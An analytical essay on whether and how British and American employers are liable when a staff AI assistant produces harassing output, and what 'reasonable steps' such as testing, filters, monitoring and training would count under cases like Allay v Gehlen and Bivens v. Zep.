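# What should count as reasonable steps when deploying conversational AI to staff

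## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A staff assistant is a conversational AI system that an employer provides for its workers. A worker types or speaks a request and the system composes a reply, such as a draft letter, a meeting summary or an answer about holiday entitlement. Nearly all replies are harmless, but occasionally one insults the worker, demeans her race or religion, or makes sexual remarks about her. Hostile output is text or speech from an AI system that would be harassment, or would contribute to it, if it came from a person.

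Employers have long been responsible for harassment by their staff. British and American law both limit that responsibility if the employer took reasonable care to prevent the harassment, and courts have spent decades deciding which training courses, policies and complaint procedures are good enough. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care when the insult comes from software. This is difficult partly because two organisations share control of the software: the supplier, which develops or sells the AI system, and the deployer, which puts it into use. In a workplace, the deployer is the employer.

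### Who controls what a staff assistant produces

A staff assistant is built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. The supplier then trains the model further, rewarding helpful and civil replies and discouraging abusive ones. This makes abuse rarer, but the model can still produce it because the text it first learned from included abuse. An employer that buys access to the finished system normally cannot change its training, but it can choose between suppliers, ask each for its test results, and find out whether the supplier might replace the model without warning.

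The system prompt supplements the training with standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation, before the worker types anything. The supplier and the deployer may each write part of it. An instruction might tell the assistant to keep a formal tone, to refuse requests for jokes about colleagues, or to direct questions about grievances to the personnel department. A deployer can correct mistakes in its part within minutes, but it can also introduce them easily, and a single line inviting the assistant to be blunt or irreverent affects every conversation in the firm. Models usually follow such instructions, but less reliably than a computer runs ordinary code.

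The third layer is the deployer's own settings and the emails, files and chat messages it lets the assistant search. The deployer uses the settings to decide which staff have access, whether a filter checks replies before they appear, and how much of each conversation the system records. When a worker asks a question, the system finds passages in the connected documents that look relevant and adds them to the text the model uses to write its reply. An old email thread in which managers mocked a colleague's accent can therefore appear in a summary she asks for. The supplier could not have prevented this through training, because the thread was in the firm's archive and not in the model.

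An employer that cannot retrain the model can still choose the product, write instructions, set filters, decide which archives to connect, tell staff what to do when something goes wrong, and switch the assistant off.

### Harassment in British and American law

Britain's *Equality Act 2010* defines harassment in section 26. The conduct must be unwanted, which distinguishes a worker who asked the assistant for an offensive joke from one who asked about her payslip. It must also relate to a protected characteristic, which for harassment means age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex or sexual orientation. And it must have the "purpose or effect" of violating the other person's dignity or of creating an "intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment" for her. Unwanted conduct of a sexual nature with the same purpose or effect is also harassment.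 So is treating someone worse because she rejected, or submitted to, conduct that was sexual or related to sex or gender reassignment.

A worker can rely on either the purpose or the effect of the conduct. If she relies on effect alone, the tribunal must take into account her perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have had that effect. Her perception is therefore necessary evidence but does not decide the case by itself.

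In *Carozzi v University of Hertfordshire & Anor* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from Britain's employment tribunals, explained how this applies to a speaker who intended no offence. Ms Carozzi, a Brazilian national, had complained about comments on her accent. The first tribunal rejected that complaint because the comments concerned how easily people could understand her and her race had not motivated them. Judge James Tayler held that this was the wrong test, because conduct can relate to a protected characteristic without being motivated by it. He gave the example of a person who uses a word without knowing that it has a history of oppression. Such a remark could still amount to harassment, although the tribunal would have to consider its effect on the listener and whether that effect was reasonable, and the judge expected some robustness from employees.

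A language model that produces a racial slur resembles that unknowing speaker in that a tribunal could find the elements of effect and relation to race without deciding whether software can intend anything. This is an argument by analogy, since *Carozzi* was about a human being. It also leaves open whether the employer is liable for the software's words, because section 26 applies to what "a person" does. Motive can still matter when the complaint is about a failure to act. In *Unite the Union v Nailard*, an earlier case that Judge Tayler distinguished, the complaint was that union officials had failed to protect a woman from harassment by others, and the Court of Appeal required a finding about whether her sex had influenced those officials. If a worker complained under section 26 that managers left a hostile assistant running, rather than that the assistant's words were themselves harassment,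 the case would be closer to *Nailard* than to *Carozzi*.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". The statute does not mention harassment, but since 1986 the Supreme Court has read those words to cover a sufficiently abusive working environment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Harassment?* (2026), courts generally require that a protected category, such as race or sex, motivated the harassment. The worker must also have experienced the environment as abusive, and a reasonable person must regard it as abusive because the mistreatment was severe or pervasive. One sexual assault may be enough, and so may milder mistreatment that happens every day.

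The leading case on that threshold is the US Supreme Court's *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993). The president of an equipment rental company had repeatedly insulted a manager, Teresa Harris, because she was a woman, and had suggested in front of others that they go to a hotel to negotiate her raise. The lower courts rejected her claim because the conduct had not been bad enough to seriously affect her psychological well-being. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a worker need not show psychological injury. It said judges should look at all the circumstances, including how often the conduct occurred, how severe it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, or "a mere offensive utterance", and whether it interfered with work. But the Court also repeated that merely uttering an offensive epithet is not enough. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but complained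 that the test left the decision to "virtually unguided juries".

A single vile reply from a staff assistant would probably not amount to unlawful harassment in the United States. The EEOC's *Harassment*, a summary by the federal agency that enforces Title VII, excludes isolated incidents "unless extremely serious". In Britain a one-off incident can amount to harassment, as the law firm Weightmans notes in its guide to the subject. American law also requires a motive, which a worker would have to persuade a court to infer from the words themselves or from the conduct of the people who chose and configured the system. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 appeal ruling that sexually degrading, gender-specific epithets can support a claim, which would give her some support.

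In January 2026, the EEOC (2026) voted 2–1 to rescind its 2024 harassment guidance, though its chair, Andrea Lucas, stressed that the statutes and the Supreme Court's precedents remain in place.

### How a reasonable-steps defence works

Vicarious liability is an employer's liability for what someone else, usually an employee, did. Section 109 of the British Act treats anything an employee does in the course of employment as also done by the employer, whether or not the employer knew or approved. But the employer is not liable if it can show that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the employee from doing that thing, or anything of that description.

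The worker must first establish that harassment took place in the course of employment. The employer can then raise the defence, but it bears the burden of proof and loses if the evidence about its precautions is thin. The word "all" makes the standard demanding, since a good written policy does not excuse an employer that neglected some other step it could reasonably have taken. The standard does not require perfection, however. An employer pleads this defence only after its precautions have failed at least once, and Parliament evidently thought that such an employer could still deserve to be excused.

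Steps taken after the event do not help an employer defend a complaint about that event. Wrigleys Solicitors' *Employer Should Have Refreshed Equality And Diversity Training As A Reasonable Step* (2021) states this rule, which follows from the statute's reference to steps "to prevent" the act. A filter that the employer installs on Tuesday cannot have prevented a remark on Monday, but it becomes part of the employer's record for any remark on Wednesday, so correcting the fault is still worthwhile.

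The American defence gives more credit for correction. The Supreme Court created it in two cases decided on the same day in 1998, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, for cases where a supervisor has created a hostile environment. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the means of prevention or correction on offer. It cannot use the defence if the harassment ended in a dismissal, demotion or similar measure against the worker. Boca Raton's defence failed because the city never distributed its harassment policy to its beach lifeguards, made no attempt to monitor their supervisors' conduct, and did not assure staff that they could complain over the heads of the harassers.

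Under American law, an employer's liability for harassment by co-workers, or by outsiders under the employer's control, depends on notice, meaning what the employer knew or should have known. According to the EEOC, the employer is liable if it had notice and failed to take prompt and appropriate corrective action. Because this is a test of negligence and not a defence, the worker has to prove it. Whether a court would compare an AI assistant for staff to a supervisor, a co-worker or a piece of equipment therefore affects who has to prove what.

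Wrigleys Solicitors observe that British employers often avoid the reasonable-steps defence because relying on it means abandoning the accused employee, who might otherwise have been a helpful witness. With an AI assistant, the employer has no such witness to lose, and the interactions leave a record. Sam Illingworth, in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (2026), describes how Microsoft's compliance software audits every interaction with Copilot and keeps prompts and answers where compliance staff can search them. With records like these, the parties will seldom need to argue about what the assistant produced, but they may well argue about whether an employer that held the records and never looked at them should have known what was in them.

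### Testing, red-teaming, monitoring and escalation

Four kinds of precaution come up often in discussions of AI systems. The first is testing, which means giving the system a prepared set of requests, before release and again after changes, and judging the replies against a stated standard. The results apply best to conversations that resemble the ones in the test.

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave badly in order to find its faults before users do. It can reveal a fault, but it does not measure how often staff will encounter it in ordinary work.

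Monitoring means checking what the system produces in real use, through automatic filters, sampled conversations or staff reports. It is the main way a deployer learns of hostile output that earlier checks missed.

An escalation route is the path by which a report of hostile output reaches someone with the power to correct the system or switch it off. A worker who can report only to a help desk without that power has no escalation route.

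### A firm of 2,000 staff

A hypothetical firm gives an AI assistant to all 2,000 of its workers. Each worker has 5 conversations with it per working day, which adds up to 2.2 million conversations across the firm in a year of 220 working days. In one of them, a worker asks for help with an ordinary task and the assistant makes a demeaning remark about her race. Nobody at the firm intended the remark.

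Harassment law starts from what happened to the individual worker, so even a failure rate as low as one in 2.2 million is relevant at most to whether the employer's precautions were reasonable. In Britain, she would have an arguable case that the reply met the definition of harassment, provided that the law can treat the assistant's words as the employer's responsibility. The harassment complaint in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *John J Campbell v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust & Anor* (2025) rested on a single racist remark, and the claim failed, but not because there was only one remark. In the United States, the same worker would have to show that the single reply was extremely serious, or find others like it.

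No court or tribunal appears to have ruled on harassment by an AI assistant provided to staff. A search of the news and the wider web on 6 December 2026 found no such decision anywhere. Wrigleys Solicitors' *Will employers be liable for harassment by an AI tool* (2025) left the question to future case law.

The disputes that have arisen are related to this one but not the same. Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* covers fabricated images of workers, which can contribute to a hostile environment when they circulate in the workplace. In those disputes, a human harasser uses the AI system as a tool. *Schuster v. Scale AI*, which Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content* describes as pending in a federal court in California, is closer in one respect, because the workers say the content itself injured them. But they were contractors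 labelling violent and toxic material to train AI models, so disturbing text was part of the job itself, not an unexpected reply from an office tool.

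## Whether a chatbot's words can be the employer's responsibility

Section 26 applies only to what "a person" does, so a tribunal would have to attribute the assistant's words to somebody whose conduct the law covers before it could ask whether the employer took reasonable steps. The worker could attribute them to the employer, an employee who used the assistant, the supplier, or the AI system. Her choice affects both her chance of winning and whether the employer can use its precautions as a defence, which it can do against some of these claims but apparently not others.

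### What changed in Britain on 30 October 2026

Section 40 of the *Equality Act 2010* forbids an employer to harass its employees and job applicants. Section 21 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025* added three subsections, which apply in England, Wales and Scotland. Under section 40(1A), an employer must not "permit a third party to harass" one of its employees. An employer does so, under section 40(1B), if the third party harasses the employee in the course of her employment and the employer has "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent it. Section 40(1C) defines a third party as "a person other than" the employer or one of its employees.

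This protection used to be much weaker. Under section 40 of the *Equality Act 2010* as first passed, an employer was liable for harassment by third parties only if it knew that the worker had suffered such harassment on at least two other occasions. In *Power to make provision about “reasonable steps”*, a set of government factsheets, officials say they know of only two cases brought under this rule between 2008 and 2013, when Parliament repealed it. The new provisions set no minimum number of incidents and cover every form of harassment in section 26. McDonald (2026) notes in *Christmas parties and third-party harassment* that compensation has no statutory cap.

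The 2025 Act also strengthened a separate duty that concerns only sexual harassment. Since 26 October 2024, section 40A of the Equality Act had required employers to take "reasonable steps" to prevent sexual harassment of their employees, and section 20 of the 2025 Act changed this to "all reasonable steps". A worker cannot sue for breach of this duty alone. Under the *Worker Protection (Amendment of Equality Act 2010) Act 2023* (2023), she must first win compensation in a claim that involved sexual harassment to some extent. The tribunal must then consider whether the employer also breached the duty, and may increase the award by up to 25%. The racial remark at the hypothetical firm would not lead to this increase.

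The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the public body that enforces equality law, can act on a breach of section 40A without waiting for an individual claim. It may not do so often. *Sexual harassment and harassment at work* (2026), by CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, reports that the EHRC told Parliament it had no extra money to enforce the stronger duty.

Section 22 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025* lets ministers make regulations listing steps that count as reasonable for preventing sexual harassment. The list may include assessments, published policies, and arrangements for reporting harassment and handling complaints. According to the factsheets, the regulations are expected in 2027/28, after a consultation. An employer will have to take the listed steps and every other step that is reasonable in its circumstances, so following the list will not guarantee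 compliance. Section 22 does not mention AI, but its reference to assessments "of a specified description" seems wide enough for ministers to require employers to test an AI assistant used by staff.

*New action to tackle harassment at work* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) confirms that the stronger duty and the third-party protection took effect on 30 October. Stephenson Harwood's *New Harassment And Trade Union-related Rights And Duties Will Come Into Force* (2026) gives the same date for the power to list steps. Ministers also promised more specific guidance from the EHRC "in due course", but a news search in November found no final version. The EHRC had consulted on a draft during the summer, and CIPD's response shows that the draft referred to AI-generated images. CIPD asked for a worked example on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings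 of real people. In those cases one person uses AI to harass another, so they offer little help with an assistant that insults a worker unprompted.

### The employer's own words

Wrigleys Solicitors considered that problem in September 2025, while the third-party provisions were still before Parliament. The firm argued that harassment requires conduct by a "person" and an AI system is not one, so the employer is not vicariously liable when a chatbot communicates with an employee without human intervention. It thought liability unlikely on the Act's present wording even if the employer had replaced staff with the AI system.

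This is a convincing reading of vicarious liability, because section 109 of the *Equality Act 2010* attributes to the employer what "a person" does in the course of employment, and software is not employed. But section 40(1) also forbids the employer itself to harass its staff, and a company is a person in law. The worker could therefore argue that the assistant's reply was the firm's own communication to her, just as an automatically generated letter about her pay would be.

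She would have some good arguments. The firm chose the assistant, instructed it and presented it to her as a source of answers. *Carozzi* shows that a tribunal can find harassment without an offensive motive, so her claim could succeed even though there was no mind behind the words. The firm would have been responsible if a personnel clerk had made the same remark, and it would be strange if replacing the clerk with software removed her protection. She could also cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's words, though that complaint was about wrong information.

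The firm would reply that it set the program to print what appears in a letter about pay, but that nobody chose the racial remark or wanted anything like it. On this view, the firm's conduct was providing a tool, which produced the remark by accident. The firm could add that Parliament amended section 40 in 2025, when chatbots were already common, and did not change the word "person". That point is not a strong one, because legislators who fix one gap in an Act have not necessarily considered the others.

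If the worker won this argument, the employer would appear to have no reasonable-steps defence at all. The defence in section 109(4) covers acts that an employee allegedly did in the course of employment, and similar words in section 40(1B) cover harassment by third parties. Section 40(1), which applies when the employer itself harasses, contains no such defence. A shopkeeper who personally abuses her assistant, for example, cannot defend herself by showing that she trained her other staff. A firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would therefore be as liable for one remark in 2.2 million conversations as a firm that had tested nothing. It could argue only that the remark did not meet the definition of harassment, for example because it was not reasonable for a remark from software to have the effect of violating the worker's dignity.

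This severity might make a tribunal hesitate. Parliament lets employers defend themselves by showing that they took precautions when the harasser is a colleague or a customer, and it is hard to see why it would have wanted a stricter rule for software. The worker could answer that an employer has more control over its software than over its customers. That is true, but an employer also has control over its employees and still has a defence when one of them harasses a colleague.

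A tribunal that disliked the result could look instead for a human decision behind the remark. An administrator who told the assistant to be irreverent was acting in the course of employment, and so was a manager who kept it running after complaints. Section 109 would make the employer liable for those acts but also give it the reasonable-steps defence. The worker would have a harder task, however, because she would have to show that the administrator's or manager's own conduct met the definition of harassment. If she complained that a manager did nothing, *Nailard* suggests she would need to show that her race had influenced his inaction.

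### An employee who prompts, adopts or forwards the output

Liability is much clearer when a person passes the words on. Wrigleys gives the example of an employee who has an AI tool draft a letter, reviews it and sends it with harassing language still in it. She has adopted the words and the AI system is her instrument, so the employer is vicariously liable unless it can establish the reasonable-steps defence. A manager who forwards an AI-written appraisal without reading it would probably be in no better position. By analogy with *Carozzi*, the appraisal could still be harassment in its effect even though he did not know what it said.

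Under section 110 of the *Equality Act 2010*, the employee who sends the message can also be personally liable, even if the employer avoids liability through the reasonable-steps defence. An employee is not liable if her employer told her that the act was lawful and she reasonably believed it. Staff might try to use this exception if their firm told them that its assistant's drafts were safe to send, but an assurance about the quality of drafts falls short of an assurance that sending a particular one is lawful.

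To defend this kind of claim, an employer would need to show that it took precautions with its staff as well as its software. These might include a rule that somebody reads each draft before it goes out, training on that rule, and discipline for staff who use the assistant to mock colleagues. The training would also have to be reasonably recent, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal made clear in *Allay v Gehlen*.

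A worker who complains about an output may have prompted it herself. If she asked the assistant for an offensive joke or tried to trick it into abusing her, she cannot call the result unwanted. But a worker who swears at the assistant for losing her document has not invited a comment on her race, and one who asks for blunt criticism of a report has agreed only to criticism of the report. A tribunal would have to compare what the worker typed with the assistant's reply, and the stored conversation would usually show both. Her earlier chats should matter less. CIPD urged the EHRC to warn employers against relying on a complainant's "previous consensual interactions" when assessing a complaint, and the same caution makes sense for a chat history full of jokes.

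If one worker provokes the assistant into producing offensive material, that does not excuse harm to another worker. Suppose a man gets the assistant to write a sexual story about a colleague and posts it in a group chat. She did not want it, and he is the harasser in the ordinary way. He need not have named her, because, as CIPD notes, sexualised jokes and pornographic images can create a hostile environment without being aimed at anyone in particular. The employer would have to show what it had done to stop staff from using the assistant like this, and a tribunal might well ask why it had not blocked such requests.

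### The supplier and the AI system as third parties

Since October 2026, a worker who was alone with the assistant, and so has no colleague to blame, can try to blame the supplier. A supplier is normally a company, so it counts as a person other than the employer or its employees, as section 40(1C) requires. She would still have to show that the supplier harassed her. Wrigleys thought such a claim unlikely to succeed, because creating or supplying a tool is not the unwanted conduct.

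That reasoning suits a program that an employer buys once and runs on its own machines. But many suppliers of staff assistants run the model on their own computers, receive each question, generate each reply, and can change the model from one day to the next. The worker could argue that such a supplier provides a continuing service and that the replies are part of what it does. The supplier would answer that none of its staff saw the exchange or knew who she was. Those facts would matter more if harassment required a motive, but they might still persuade a tribunal that the supplier had not engaged in any conduct towards her.

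If the supplier did count as the harasser, the employer could rely on its precautions, though on slightly different terms from section 109, which requires the employer to prove its defence. Under section 40(1B), failing to take all reasonable steps is part of the wrong itself. The worker may therefore need some evidence that a reasonable step was missing before the Act's general rule on burden of proof requires the employer to explain itself. This could be an obstacle for someone who has never seen the supplier's test results or the firm's settings.

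The official advice on third parties applies fairly well to suppliers. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, lists steps in *Third party harassment* that include regular risk assessments, incident records and reviews of supplier contracts. It also recommends that employers write down why they rejected a step. The law firm DLA Piper warns in *Employment Rights Act* that an employer may sometimes have to end its relationship with a third party. For a staff assistant, that would mean changing supplier or switching the assistant off.

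The government factsheets accept that employers can do less about third parties than about their own staff, and need not "foresee the wholly unforeseeable". An occasional abusive reply from a language model is not wholly unforeseeable, since suppliers train their models specifically to avoid it. A small firm could more plausibly argue that it could not make a large supplier disclose its tests or change its terms. The tribunal might then ask whether the firm could have bought from another supplier.

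An employer can also ask the supplier for an indemnity, a promise to cover the employer's losses. McDonald, writing about hired party venues, notes that an indemnity may cover the cost of a claim but does not prevent one. Wrigleys doubts that suppliers of AI systems would agree to one for harassment claims.

The worker might do better to argue that the supplier is the employer's agent, meaning someone with authority to act on its behalf. Section 109(2) of the *Equality Act 2010* treats an agent's authorised acts as the employer's too, and the defence in section 109(4) applies only to employees' acts, so the employer's precautions would again be no excuse. The Act's official notes give the example of a landlord who may be liable when his rent collector harasses an Asian couple, even if he knew nothing about it. An agent who is not an employee also meets the definition of a third party, so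 a worker could plead both, but she would prefer agency. Authority would be hard to prove, because a firm that buys software does not obviously appoint the seller to speak for it.

One could still argue that the AI system itself is the third party. This would give the employer the most suitable defence, since it would have to show that it took all reasonable steps to prevent the system from harassing staff, and the tribunal would examine its testing, filters, monitoring and escalation. But section 40(1C) again requires a person, a word that in British statutes ordinarily covers human beings, companies and other organisations, but not software. Acas's examples are all people, such as customers, patients, contractors and visitors to conferences. The notes to the original section 40 of the *Equality Act 2010* described third parties as those over whom the employer "does not have direct control".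 Parliament has since repealed that version, but the description fits a customer far better than a program the employer can switch off. The argument will probably fail unless Parliament changes the definition.

### Health and safety law as an alternative

Wrigleys suggested that, if an AI system is a workplace tool, health and safety law may be a better framework than employment law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Britain's main statute in the field, requires employers to ensure their employees' health, safety and welfare so far as is reasonably practicable. An employer can breach this duty without anyone being a harasser, so the difficulty over the word "person" does not arise.

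Courts have also long applied the employer's excuse to machinery. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), they have weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and an employer may omit a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. On that test, an employer would find it hard to justify omitting a cheap filter that blocked most racial abuse, but easier to justify not having a person read every reply before it appeared.

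The worker, however, has a poor remedy. Inspectors enforce the 1974 Act through notices and prosecutions, and section 47 prevents her from suing for breach of its general duties. She could sue in negligence, but the courts compensate recognised psychiatric illness, not hurt feelings. If she became ill, she might also invoke the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969. When a defect in equipment provided by an employer injures a worker, and the defect is the fault of a third party such as the manufacturer, that Act treats the employer as negligent too. She would have to persuade a court that a chatbot on a supplier's computers is equipment, and that one abusive reply shows a defect that was somebody's fault.

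The Equality Act allows compensation for injury to feelings, which is the harm a demeaning remark usually does. Health and safety law could give regulators a workable standard for AI assistants for staff, but most workers insulted by one would receive no compensation under that law.

### *Bivens v. Zep* and the American rules on outsiders

American courts disagree about when an employer is responsible for harassment by people who do not work for it. In *Bivens v. Zep, Inc.* (8 August 2025), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, adopted a rule that strongly favours employers.

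*Sixth Circuit Limits Employer Liability for Harassment by Nonemployees*, by Wentz and Mills, describes a case in which a sales representative told her supervisor in August 2021 that a customer had taken her into his office, locked the door and asked her more than once whether they could date. The supervisor moved the account to another team so that she would not have to deal with the customer again. That autumn the company cut 23 jobs, including hers. She sued over the customer's behaviour and the loss of her job.

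The trial court applied the notice-based negligence rule that the EEOC recommends and most appeals courts follow. It rejected the harassment claim because Zep had had no warning about the customer and had responded promptly.

The Sixth Circuit agreed with the result but replaced the rule. It reasoned that Title VII applies to an employer that itself intentionally treats someone worse because of sex. Agency law lets courts attribute an employee's conduct to the employer, but a customer is not the employer's agent, and the judges found no legal way to attribute his intent to the business. They declined to follow the EEOC's guidelines because those do not bind courts. Under the court's rule, an employer is liable for harassment by an outsider only if it intended the harassment to occur. The court used tort law's definition of intent, under which a person intends a result if he desires it or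 is substantially certain that it will follow from his actions.

Under the negligence rule, an employer would seldom be liable for a purchased chatbot's first hostile reply if it had no warning. Its position would be weaker if its own tests had produced similar replies or its records contained earlier ones. Once a worker reported the problem, the employer would have to correct it promptly. The rule can also apply fairly easily to a harasser that is not human. In *Dunn v. Washington County Hospital* (2005), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, allowed a nurse to pursue a claim over harassment by a doctor who was not the hospital's employee. Judge Frank Easterbrook gave the example of a patient's pet macaw that bit women but not men. He wrote that a hospital that did nothing would be responsible for exposing women to those conditions, even though nobody can reason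 with a bird. The macaw was only an illustration, but a worker could readily use it to argue that an employer is responsible for exposing staff to an abusive chatbot.

Under *Bivens*, the same worker would have to show that her employer wanted the abuse or was substantially certain of it. If an assistant produced one hostile reply in every 100,000 conversations, the firm with 2.2 million conversations a year should expect about 22 such replies annually. A manager who knew that rate would be practically certain that some of the firm's workers would receive abuse, but would not know which ones.

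That knowledge probably falls short of intent. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, suggests limiting the substantial-certainty test to harm to a particular person or a small group. Without such a limit, any railway that carried enough passengers would be treated as intending its accidents. A firm that knew its assistant kept abusing one particular worker, and still required her to use it, would be much closer to intending the harm. Wentz and Mills similarly expect that forcing an employee to keep working with an abusive customer will at some point amount to intentional conduct by the employer.

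A worker in Ohio could also argue that *Bivens* does not apply to chatbots, because the case involved a customer with his own intent, whereas an employer selects and installs a chatbot. This argument might free her from the rule about outsiders, but she would still have to prove that the employer treated her worse because of her race or sex, and buying a faulty product for the whole workforce is weak evidence of that.

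She might do better to argue agency, since the decision in *Bivens* depended on there being none. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that the software company's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with its customers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given its software the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants nationwide aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

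Mobley is also suing the supplier rather than the employers, so his case would only indirectly help a worker with a hostile assistant. The worker's argument would be strongest if the assistant allocated shifts or judged performance, because the employer would then have delegated part of a supervisor's job. It would be much weaker if the assistant only drafted letters and found documents.

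## Training that was too old and training that was enough: Allay v Gehlen and Campbell v Sheffield

An employer can escape liability for harassment by an employee if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The Equality Act does not explain "all reasonable steps", so tribunals have worked out its meaning case by case, often by examining staff training. The employers in *Allay (UK) Ltd v Gehlen* (2021) and *Campbell v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals* (2025) had both trained the harasser, but only the hospital trust in *Campbell* succeeded in its defence. Tribunals will probably look to both decisions when they apply the duties in force since October 2026, which use the same phrase.

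### A year of remarks at Allay

Mr Gehlen, who described himself as of Indian origin, joined Allay as a senior data analyst on 3 October 2016. A colleague, Mr Pearson, made racist remarks to him at least once a month while he worked there. According to the law firm Blake Morgan's *EAT upholds finding that staff training on harassment was stale*, Pearson said that Gehlen should go and work in a corner shop, referred to his brown skin, and said that he drove a Mercedes like all Indians. WorkNest's *Court rules ‘stale’ training not enough to defend harassment claim* also lists an alleged comment that Gehlen was "stealing jobs". Gehlen said that on another occasion Pearson asked why he was in the country and a colleague laughed.

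Two colleagues heard racist remarks and took no action. In August 2017 Gehlen complained to the customer services manager, who told him to take it to the personnel department and did nothing else. Gehlen complained again after Allay dismissed him the following month because of concerns about his performance. Allay's investigation confirmed that Pearson had made racist comments, though Pearson called them "racial banter", and the company sent Pearson on another equality course.

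Gehlen brought claims for direct race discrimination and racial harassment. He lost on discrimination but won on harassment, and the tribunal awarded him £5,030.63.

Allay relied on its training. Pearson and the customer services manager had attended a session on equality and diversity on 15 January 2015 and another on bullying and harassment on 11 February 2015. The tribunal found this training "clearly stale" and held that Allay should have refreshed it. It exaggerated in placing the sessions "several years before the events", since they were about 20 months old when Gehlen started work and about 31 months old when he left.

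Allay appealed, arguing that the tribunal had not properly engaged with the defence. Judge James Tayler, who later decided *Carozzi*, and two lay members dismissed the appeal in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Allay (UK) Ltd v Mr S Gehlen* (2021). According to the headnote in Employment Cases Update's *Allay (UK) Ltd v Gehlen UKEAT/0031/20/AT* (2021), they thought the first tribunal could have made more detailed findings but was entitled to conclude that the training no longer worked.

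The panel also criticised what Allay had taught, and the barrister Joseph England (2021) quotes the criticisms at length in *A statutory defence for discrimination*. Allay's equal opportunities policy did not mention harassment. Its anti-bullying and harassment procedure mentioned harassment only in its title and never mentioned race. On its training slides, Allay defined harassment as "behaviour which is intended to trouble or annoy someone" and left out race and racial stereotypes. The panel concluded that the policies and training were not "very impressive, even for a relatively small employer".

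The definition on the slides was wrong because conduct can be harassment by its effect, whatever the speaker intended. A man who thought he was joking could have read Allay's slide and decided that he was complying with it. The law blog Employment Law Worldview similarly criticises Allay's materials for reinforcing the mistaken belief that a lack of intent is an excuse. The first tribunal had accepted that the training covered racial harassment. A trainer may well have discussed race aloud, but the appeal panel found no mention of it on the slides.

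### The three questions a tribunal asks

The method for judging an employer's precautions comes from *Canniffe v East Riding of Yorkshire Council*, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided in 2000 under the Sex Discrimination Act 1975. That Act gave a similar defence to employers that had taken the steps that were reasonably practicable. As Personnel Today reported, a colleague had subjected Ms Canniffe to serious harassment, including sexual assault. The council had a harassment policy and had told all its employees about it. The first tribunal dismissed her claim because it found that no better implementation of the policy would have stopped the colleague.

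Ms Canniffe won her appeal. The first tribunal had stopped once it decided that no further steps would have prevented the harassment. It should have identified what the council did, then considered whether the council could have taken further reasonably practicable steps, whether or not they would have prevented the harassment. XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* sets out the ruling as two questions in that order.

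In *Gehlen*, the panel separated the method into three questions:

1. What steps did the employer take?
2. Were those steps reasonable?
3. Should the employer reasonably have taken any other steps?

Allay had held two training sessions and put written policies in its staff handbook. Training staff was a reasonable step, even if the content was poor. But Allay should also have repeated the training, so its defence failed. The panel called the standard a "high threshold" and said the defence was meant to encourage employers to take significant and effective action against discrimination.

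### How likely effect and cost count

*Canniffe* left some doubt about whether a tribunal could consider how well a precaution was likely to work. Allay argued that effectiveness "must be irrelevant to the test of reasonableness". This would have helped Allay, which could prove that it had provided training but not that the training had done much good. The panel rejected the argument as a "brave submission" and followed a later decision of the Court of Appeal, whose rulings bind the Employment Appeal Tribunal.

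That decision was *Croft v Royal Mail Group Plc (formerly Consignia Group plc)*, from July 2003. Croft transitioned while working for Royal Mail. According to *Croft v Royal Mail*, by the campaign group Sex Matters, Croft complained that some colleagues still used "he, him and mate", and objected to having to use a unisex toilet. The first tribunal found that Royal Mail had taken reasonable steps to prevent discrimination by its staff, and two appeals failed.

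The Court of Appeal held that an employer may consider a step's likely effect, and whether the time, effort and expense would be out of proportion to it. Croft and Royal Mail had agreed on a low-key approach, so some further measures might have been counterproductive as well as costly. Such measures may not be reasonable if they are "likely to achieve little or nothing". But the court added that likely effect was not the only consideration.

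*Canniffe* and *Croft* are easier to reconcile if one separates what an employer could have expected beforehand from what a tribunal learns afterwards. The tribunal can decide whether a missing step was reasonable by asking how much good it seemed likely to do and what it would have cost. If it finds that the step was reasonable, the employer cannot save its defence by showing that this harasser would have taken no notice. The law firm WFW likewise reads *Gehlen* as meaning that the defence fails if the employer missed a reasonable step, even one that would not have prevented the harassment.

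The panel in *Gehlen* said that a tribunal can consider a step reasonable without finding that it would "more likely than not" have prevented discrimination of the kind in question. But a step with no realistic prospect of success is unlikely to be reasonable. An employer that says a further step would have been useless has to prove it.

An invented example shows why the lower threshold is sensible. Suppose an employer could take five cheap measures, each of which would independently stop one incident in five. If employers had to take only measures that were more likely than not to prevent a given incident, this one could omit all five, although together they would stop about two thirds of incidents (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Most workplace precautions are probably like this. A poster or an annual reminder seldom stops a determined harasser, but an employer that uses several such measures may well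 have fewer incidents.

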